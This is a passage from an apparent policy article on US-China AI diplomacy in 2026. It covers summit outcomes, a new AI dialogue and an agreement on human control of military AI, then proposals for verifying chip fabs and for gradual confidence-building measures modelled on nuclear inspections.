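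*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave American rules on advanced AI unchanged, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Later that month, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these announcements mentioned chips or fabs.

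Support for preparing an agreement is stronger inside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. According to IFP, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, formerly head of Google DeepMind, and others have suggested they would support managing the pace of development. None of these statements commits a company to a limit on chips.

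IFP recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that a government and industry consortium build and test the technology. It also recommends tighter controls on chipmaking tools to extend the American lead. These two aims conflict, because China has less reason to open its fabs to inspectors while the US is trying to keep those fabs behind. However, the US could offer to relax the tool controls in negotiations, and Friedman suggests conditional relief from export controls as part of a gradual approach.

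Friedman would start with small steps such as crisis hotlines, reciprocal notifications and limited access to declared civilian data centres. The incident channel agreed in September is one such step. Nuclear inspections also grew gradually. Baker points out that the IAEA's system began with research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and that the US and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A comparable start for fabs would be to exchange declarations of capacity, or to publish a fingerprint of chip records, years before either side admitted the other's inspectors to a cleanroom.
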